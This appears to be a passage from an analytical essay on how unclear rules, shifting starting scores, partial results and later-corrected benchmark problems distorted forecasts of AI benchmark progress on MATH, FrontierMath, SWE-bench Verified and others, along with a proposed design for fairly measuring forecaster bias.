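The expert panel's time-horizon question resolves on METR's own figures, so a fault in METR's scale that affects old and new systems alike hardly matters to a forecaster. Forecasters on percentage benchmarks often lacked that protection. Some questions had unclear rules, others had starting scores that changed while people were still answering, and a few used tests that their owners corrected after the forecasts were in. Several of these changes were larger than the errors the contests measured.

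### Which scores count

In June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%, set without a calculator or code. In August, GPT-4 scored 84.3% using a tool to write and run code, and readers of Steinhardt's 2023 review disagreed about whether such scores should count.

Readers disagreed about whether a model's score on MATH should count if it had used a calculator or code. One, who had helped collect the human scores on MATH, thought it should not. The people tested had worked without calculators, and many competition problems become much easier with a computer, because a short program can try 1,000 possible answers. Another reader thought the ban was arbitrary, since the calculator runs on the same hardware as the model. The written rules did not settle the argument. The ban was in a comment from early 2022 under one Metaculus question, and a reader found nothing in the text of another question that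 excluded code.

The 84.3% came too late for the questions due in June 2023, but it shows how much depended on the rule:

| Forecast for June 2023 | Median | Error if the result is 69.6% | Error if the result is 84.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind (July 2022) | 64.1% | 5.5 points too low | 20.2 points too low |
| Steinhardt | About 73% | 3.4 points too high | 11.3 points too low |
| Metaculus | 74% | 4.4 points too high | 10.3 points too low |

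The two scores differ by 0.85 in log-odds, about as much as the record rose in the year to June 2023. The comparison is rough because the two systems were also trained differently.

AI Digest's 2025 survey had different rules on repeated attempts for different tests. On RE-Bench, Binksmith and colleagues accepted a starting score that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached by making 128 attempts at each task, with an automatic scorer picking the best. On SWE-bench Verified, they accepted only single attempts, because programmers at work cannot see the hidden tests that would identify the best attempt. Both rules are defensible, but the SWE-bench Verified rule disqualified a score that many respondents had already used.

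### Starting points that moved

In the middle of the survey, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, the best of five attempts, and 24% on FrontierMath. The previous record on SWE-bench Verified was 55%. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 of the 413 ranked forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it.

The survey's dates therefore determined the size and direction of its FrontierMath error, because the accurate median combined low forecasts made before the announcement with high ones made after it.

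On SWE-bench Verified, the record under the organisers' own rule was 62% at the end of December, so anyone who started from 71.7% started almost 10 points too high. The gain from 71.7% to the median forecast of 88% is 1.06 units of log-odds. Adding the same gain to 62% gives about 83%, which is 2 points above the actual result instead of 7. This correction is rough, because the median also includes people who answered earlier. Epoch AI found that some of the lower forecasts still started from 55%, probably because the organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened.

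On FrontierMath, OpenAI measured the starting score and Epoch AI measured the final one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three reasons why OpenAI's scores were higher: better software around the model, more computing power per problem, or a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290).

Epoch AI also changed its method before the question closed, raising the token limit per problem tenfold on 13 November 2025 because more and more systems were running out of tokens. The record was 29% three days before the change and 40.7% by the end of the year. New models account for at least some of that increase, but the higher limit probably helped too. The expert panel's median forecast of 31% might have been closer under the old limit.

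The survey's revenue question also started from an outdated figure. The organisers gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start. The outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the gap between the forecast and the actual $30.4 billion, and the rest arose because revenue grew faster than forecasters expected.

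### Results from part of a test

The RE-Bench question was settled by Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13, which covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Nobody had tested the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The median forecast was 1.1, which Gemini 3 Pro's seven-task score would have matched if it had averaged about 1.03 on the two missing tasks. With a lower average on those tasks, the forecast would have been too high instead of too low.

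The missing tasks could easily make that much difference, because the survey's estimates of the best achievable score range from 1.25 to 2.53 across tasks. The best achievable average over five tasks ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are left out.

The late correction raised OSWorld's result from 66.3% to 72.6%, moving it from well below the 72.4% that computer science students scored to just above it. Even the corrected score does not measure quite what respondents had forecast. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and have since rewritten a tenth of the instructions, and another tenth of the tasks use live data from the web.

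Leaving out a task sometimes makes little difference to the measured error. Anthropic did not run one Cybench task, but including it would have changed the score only from 82% to 80% or 82.5%, and the forecast of 62% would have been far too low either way.

### Faulty and corrected tests

On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after a human review, the share was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrections and five removals among the 300 problems in the three easier tiers, which the 2025 contests asked about, and 12 corrections and seven removals among the 50 in Tier 4. Rankings stayed similar, but scores rose "across the board", according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

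In the easier tiers, 172 problems, or 57%, were free of errors. If no system could score on a faulty problem, the 40.7% record at the end of 2025 corresponds to 71% of the sound ones. The survey's median forecast of 40% nearly matched the record, but it would have been about 31 points too low on a test without errors. This 31-point error is an upper limit, because systems may have scored on some faulty problems. Comparing the forecasts with the old version's result is fair in one respect, because forecasters extrapolated from starting scores that the same errors had lowered.

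The comparison is less fair when the benchmark version changes between the forecast and the result. The September 2026 record of 94% is on the corrected version. A system that solved 94% of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would have scored 54% on the old version, one point below the expert panel's median forecast of 55% for the end of 2027. The panel's forecast was therefore far too low for the corrected version but about right so far for the old one, though the experts had assumed that the problems were sound.

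AI Digest anticipated this problem in its 2026 survey, which asks about FrontierMath Tier 4. According to the rule in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market on the same question, if Epoch AI releases an updated version "with comparable difficulty", the question resolves on that version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record of 38% on the old version. Before the correction, traders' odds implied a median of about 68% and a 16% chance of a score of 80% or more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 88% on the day Epoch AI released the corrected version.

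It is unclear how much of that surprise came from the correction. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article based partly on secondary leaderboards, reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% on the old Tier 4 to 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. That is doubtful, because the first score is 17 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, the second is 29 or 30 of 41, and Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in the whole tier. The correction could explain the entire rise only if GPT-5.5 had solved nearly all of them. Luck or different settings probably contributed.

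The faults in SWE-bench Verified had a different effect, because forecasts for that test were too high. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many had tests that reject correct solutions. In one, the tests call a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name fails.

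Systems have solved some of those 82 problems. If nobody could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, below both the survey's median of 88% and the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted. Epoch AI's runs had together solved 87% of the test, which must include at least 17 of the faulty problems, and GPT-5.2 alone solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI's explanation is that the models had seen the answers during training. On one task, GPT-5.2 cited a detail from the software's later release notes in its written reasoning, and all the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

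The faults therefore lowered the highest score a system could reach without having seen the answers, and leaked answers partly offset this. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record gained in the six months before the audit. If the record-holder, at 80.9%, had also solved 31 faulty problems, it solved about 89% of the sound ones, close to the survey's 88%. It may have solved some of the sound problems from memory too. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of a test on which its competitors do well, but its count of faulty problems is consistent with the slowdown that had puzzled Epoch AI. Epoch AI had doubted in its review that faults could explain the slowdown, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%, whereas the audit found a rate of 16% or more.

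### Which tests organisers choose

Contests favour tests that are hard and mostly unsolved, since nobody learns much from forecasting a score that is already 97%. A record cannot fall, so a forecast for a new test has far more room to be too low than too high, as on MATH in 2022. The room on either side depends on where the test stands when organisers choose it:

| Question | Record shown | Median forecast | Could be too low by | Could be too high by | Actual error |
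|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2025 (before o3) | 2% | About 10% | 90 points | 8 points | About 30 too low |
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 87 points | 6 points | 37.6 too low |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 40 points | 36 points | 12.6 too low |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 62% | 38 points | 27 points | 20 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 55% | 88% | 12 points | 33 points | 7.1 too high |

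The large underestimates are on the tests where the forecast left the most room for a higher score, and the only overestimate is on the test where it left the least. The average error in points therefore leans towards underprediction in a contest made up of new, hard tests, and towards overprediction in one made up of nearly solved tests.

Scores on a new test may also be low only because developers have not worked on it yet. The first serious attempt then brings a jump, as when o3 reached 24% on FrontierMath less than two months after the test came out. Forecasters could learn to expect such jumps, so the jumps do not excuse low forecasts. But a contest that asked only about new tests would make underestimates look more common than they are.

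Organisers also tend to drop tests as scores approach the ceiling. AI Digest asked about FrontierMath's easier tiers for 2025 and about Tier 4 for 2026. This keeps the questions interesting but removes the tests on which forecasts are most likely to be too high. Manifold similarly reissued its FrontierMath market with new answer ranges during 2025 because AI had "already exceeded expectations".

### Ten questions that depend on the same models

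Suppose a contest has ten benchmark questions, all due on the same day, and eight results are above their median forecasts. If the forecasts were unbiased and the questions independent, eight or more results would be above the median only 5.5% of the time, so this looks like good evidence of bias.

Suppose that the same few new models set all ten records. In half of all years those models are better than people expected, and each result has an 80% chance of being above the median forecast. In the other half they are worse, and the chance is 20%. On average, half of the results are above the median, so the forecasts are still unbiased. But in 34% of years, eight or more of the ten results are above it.

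Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of questions, meaning the number of independent questions that would give an equally reliable average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, which is 0.36. Ten questions then give about as much information as 2.4 independent ones. A hundred would give only as much as 2.7, because each additional question mostly repeats information about the same models.

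The 80% and 20% are invented, but real benchmark results do move together. Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate with scores on the survey's other three tests, perhaps because all five measure the same underlying ability. It also reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts scores on individual benchmarks well. But the results are not fully dependent on each other, since the survey's forecasts for the same year ranged from 20 points too low to 7 points too high.

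Binksmith and colleagues found that most answers in the survey were positively correlated, so people who expected a high score on one test tended to expect high scores on the others. In a year of fast progress, optimists will therefore do well on many questions at once without necessarily being better forecasters.

### What a fair test of bias would need

To measure bias properly, organisers would have to settle most of these matters before anyone made a forecast. They would publish the version of each test, the tools and number of attempts allowed, the spending limit, and who would measure the result. They would keep a copy of the original test so they could score the same systems on both versions if somebody corrected it. They would also measure the starting and final scores in the same way, and record the date of every forecast to show how a release such as o3 had changed people's answers.

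The rules would also need a deadline for testing the newest systems. AI Digest's rules for 2026 let the organisers decide whether to count a model released in December but not tested until January. That is sensible for an informal survey, but a test of bias should not depend on a decision the organisers make after seeing the score.

Organisers could reduce the effect of test selection by drawing tests at random from a public list that covers low, medium and high scores, and by keeping each test until its last date even if it saturates. They should judge bias by how often results exceed the forecast median, or by the percentile of the forecast at which each result falls, because errors in points depend heavily on how far the score can rise or fall from the forecast.

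The hardest requirement to meet is having enough questions. If forecasters have a moderate bias, with 70% of results above their medians instead of 50%, a contest needs about 47 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If ten questions a year count as only 2.4 independent ones, collecting that many takes about twenty years. Detecting a severe bias, with 90% of results above the median, takes only about ten independent questions, or about four years.

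Spreading questions over the year would shorten the wait, while asking more of them on the same day would hardly help. Five rounds of two questions each are equivalent to about 7.4 independent questions a year, which cuts the wait from twenty years to between six and seven. This works only if people make new forecasts for every round and a surprise in one round does not carry over to the next, as the surprise from Minerva's score did in Hypermind's 2021 forecasts for MATH.
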